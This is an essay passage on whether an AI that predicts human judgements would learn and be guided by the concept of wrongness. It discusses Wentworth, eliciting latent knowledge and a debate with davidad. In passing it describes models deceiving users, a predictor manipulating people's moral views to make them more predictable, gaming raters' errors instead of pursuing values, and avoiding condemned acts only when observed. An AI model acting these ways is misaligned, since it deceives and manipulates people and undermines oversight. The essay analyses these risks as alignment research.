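A very powerful predictor might not need a summary. Wentworth accepts that a model which simulated every molecule in a group of people would predict whatever they said and did about right and wrong. The model would contain their values only in the sense that the people themselves do. No part of the model would correspond to "wrong", and anyone trying to find the people's values in it would still have to work out where to look.

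He answers that such a simulation would need far too many resources. Reasoning at the lowest level is correct, but it could require exponentially more computing power than using the right summaries, or enormous amounts of data. The simulator would also have to find out the state of every molecule first. Real systems have to limit the computation and data they use, and without summaries they would have to handle far more than the 255 numbers in the invented example.

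More realistically, the predictor might replace "wrong" with several finer concepts. People's reactions might depend on two features, such as how much an act hurts someone and how disgusting it is, which each person weighs differently. If each feature is simply present or absent, the predictor needs three numbers for how often the combinations occur and four for each person's reactions, or 35 in total for eight people. That is about twice as many as for a single variable, but the extra numbers are worth having if people's reactions share patterns that "wrong" leaves out. The more data and computing power a system has, the more such distinctions it can make.

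To predict whether two lights will match, colour scientists use the standard observer's three totals instead of colour words, but those totals depend on human responders just as "red" does. Similarly, variables for harm and disgust might be more precise than "wrong", but if the predictor chose them because they explain human reactions, they would still be tied to those reactions.

The predictor would also have to forecast what people say, and people say "that was wrong" far more often than they list an act's features. Verdicts and apologies often depend on an overall judgement. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* contrasts the ancient Greeks' concepts of fundamental physics, which we have replaced, with their concept of a dog, which we have kept. There may be no better way to predict what people will call a dog than to use the features they use themselves. Similarly, a predictor might discard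 our theories of why acts are wrong but keep a way of telling which acts we will call wrong. It may have to calculate the answer from other variables each time, and the concept would then survive as something the system can derive rather than as one of its basic terms.

### What people condemn and what merits condemnation

The hidden variable in the example stands for whatever makes people condemn an act. In a society that approves of slavery, the variable would not apply to slavery, and extending it to slavery would not improve the predictor's forecasts of what people now say. If wrong acts are those that merit condemnation, the predictor seems to have learned a concept other than wrongness.

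Better training would not obviously help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a drone that sends its camera and laser measurements to a human operator. The AI and the operator both receive the measurements, but neither directly observes the actual shapes and sizes of the objects, though the AI may be much better at guessing them. A training objective cannot depend directly on anything hidden from the developers, so they have to reward the AI based on what they can observe. The same problem is harder for merit, because someone could go and measure the object in front of the drone, but developers can check whether an act merits condemnation only by making another moral judgement.

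But people also argue, feel regret and change their minds about what they condemn, and a system that has to predict them over many years must anticipate this. In the discussion of Wentworth's 2024 essay, one participant described watching a cousin grow up and having some idea in advance of what the cousin would come to value. The participant also pointed out that students' mistakes on a mathematics problem are easier to predict if you know the correct answer. Perhaps a good predictor would represent what people would condemn after careful reflection as well as what they condemn now.

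That would be a big improvement and would bring the predictor's concept close to the theories of Lewis and Smith. But in mathematics we can find the correct answer without asking what the students will eventually think. The predictor's idea of reflection would come only from how people actually change their minds, and both argument and propaganda change minds. It could learn which changes people describe as progress, but people taken in by propaganda also describe their change as progress. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* suggests that the most natural abstraction of human values may not be the values we would be happy for a powerful system to pursue if we were fully informed.

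The researcher known as davidad is more hopeful. In a 2026 debate, *Dialogue*, he says that the leading language models have grasped what it is to be good and no longer merely mirror human values. He argues that the most efficient way to become capable involves learning almost all human concepts and then correcting them by looking for a more coherent account of the cases. His opponent replies that neither people nor models have discovered any such abstraction, and that models give contradictory moral answers depending on how someone phrases the question.

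Davidad's evidence is weak. He says that he regained his confidence largely by talking to the models, and he agrees that they often try to deceive their users. As an example of what a grasp of goodness could settle, he said that abortion in the first few weeks has almost no moral weight, and his opponent disagreed at once. His argument about coherence is better, since a learner that removed the inconsistencies in our judgements might well notice some of our mistakes. But correcting our concept for coherence would give the predictor a more consistent version of what we condemn, and values can be consistent and still terrible, like those of the imaginary creatures who calmly approve of tormenting captives.

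This objection would also apply to us, since we learned the word "wrong" from what other people condemned, and nobody showed us merit directly. If we still have a concept of merited condemnation, learning from this kind of data can't be what prevents a predictor from having one. A more likely difference is that we take part in moral arguments. When someone gives us a reason to condemn an act, we have to decide whether to accept it. A system that only forecasts the argument can work out who will be persuaded without taking a side.

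### A concept that moves with people

Suppose that everyone comes to approve of cruelty to animals. A predictor that keeps learning will have to adjust its variable to stay accurate, and the variable will soon stop applying to cruelty. In effect, such a system follows the flexible reading of "wrong", on which the people in each situation fix what the word applies to. If its makers had stopped training it before the change, its variable would still apply to cruelty, as on the rigid reading, but its forecasts would be inaccurate.

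The predictor could avoid choosing if it also had to predict the past. To work out how a jury in 1750 would have judged a theft, it would need a variable for what people condemned in 1750, which it could keep alongside one for people today. With enough historical data, it would have many such concepts, each for a particular group at a particular time. If people stopped condemning cruelty, it could then correctly report that they used to condemn it. But prediction would give it no reason to treat any one group's judgments as correct.

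The problem is harder when the predictor itself causes the change. Suppose millions of people ask an AI whether most people would condemn reading a partner's messages, and it mistakenly answers that they would not. Some of those who disapproved decide that they were being old-fashioned, and in a few years the answer is true. New data will then match the AI's answer, leaving no error to correct. An inaccurate forecast about the colour of a tomato could not make itself true this way, because tomatoes look red to us whatever anyone predicts.

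The two speakers in *Dialogue* agree that talking with AI systems influences people. Davidad's opponent says spending a long time with anything changes our associations, our tastes and our sense of whose opinion matters. Davidad accepts this and adds that the models adapt to us even faster than we adapt to them. Neither measured the size of these effects.

Teachers, novelists and friends also influence what people condemn, and we don't conclude that they lack the concept of wrongness. But a teacher who changes a pupil's mind can ask whether the change was for the better. The predictor can evaluate the change only if it has a standard other than accuracy, because its forecasts may be equally accurate whether people's judgements improve or get worse. It could even make its task easier by choosing what to say so that people become more predictable. The risk therefore depends on how the system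 uses its concepts as well as which ones it has.

### Describing with a concept and being guided by it

Someone can use a concept to describe things without being guided by it. In the grid game, player A learned the category "rim" to predict B, but A still scores nothing for a white rim and uses the category to get in B's way. Similarly, a con artist needs to understand trust well, including what earns it and how people feel when someone betrays it. The reasons for keeping value concepts for prediction are all reasons to use them for describing.

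Wentworth makes a similar distinction in *Alignment By Default* between learning human values and pointing to them, for example by making them a system's goal. He thought a system was likely to learn them, but even if it had a simple representation of them, he put the chance that further training would lead it to pursue them at only 10–20%. The difficulty is that developers have to train the system on some record of what people want, such as ratings of its answers. The system can score well by using its concept of human values, but it may score better by modelling how people give ratings, including their mistakes. Wentworth hoped the ratings would be good enough to direct the system to human values but too noisy for it to learn the raters' habits, though he admitted that there might be no such middle ground.

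Differences between a system's concept of "good" and ours would also matter much more if the system adopted its concept as a goal. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* illustrates this with image recognition. A classifier may agree with us about almost every ordinary photograph of an apple, yet confidently identify one as a toaster after someone alters it in ways we barely notice. Its concept of an apple matches ours on the pictures it is likely to be given, but not on every possible picture. Similarly, a predictor whose concept of goodness differs slightly from ours will make a few bad forecasts. If it instead searches for the action that scores best on that concept, it may find exactly the cases where its concept differs from ours.

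Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, describe a simpler mismatch: an AI that labelled pictures "wolf" when they had snow in the background. They warn that even when a model's representations correspond to ours, it may not use the concepts as people do. A predictor could likewise learn to recognise wrong acts by the angry language around them. This would work well for newspaper reports but wouldn't help it judge an act that nobody had yet discussed.

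Using a value concept to describe and being guided by it may not be completely separate. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that a system can know what "honesty" means without being motivated by it. But it argues that current AI systems have to understand such concepts very early in their development, which makes the concepts more likely to shape their motivation. Natural selection, by contrast, could not aim our ancestors' motives directly at genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. This argument is reasonable for AI systems that developers train to be honest and helpful, but it gives no reason to expect the same of a system whose only task is to predict us.

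In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, one participant thought that "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept for any mind that models humans, but did not expect an AI to use it internally as a human does. A person who finds a proof easy to understand can rely on it in the next step of their reasoning. An AI that predicts this needs the concept only to forecast what the person will do. "Cruel" may be similar, since a predictor could use it only to form expectations, without using it as we do to decide how to act and whom to trust.

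The comparison with colour gives good support to the claim that a predictor would keep value concepts for describing people. A system without eyes could have a concept of red, as people blind from birth do, and it would need one to predict when drivers will stop at traffic lights. Most of what it needed to know about red would be about drivers and lamps.

Colour gives much less support to the idea that the concept would guide the system, because believing that something is red doesn't commit anyone to caring about it. McDowell would say that someone who fully recognises cruelty is already moved by it, but that is a claim about how value differs from colour. On his view, a predictor that remained unmoved would have only an outsider's grasp of the concept. Such a system might still have practical reasons to avoid acts that we condemn. For example, if it depended on people for electricity, it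 would have a reason not to anger them. But that would be a reason to avoid being condemned, and it would disappear whenever the system could be sure that nobody would find out.
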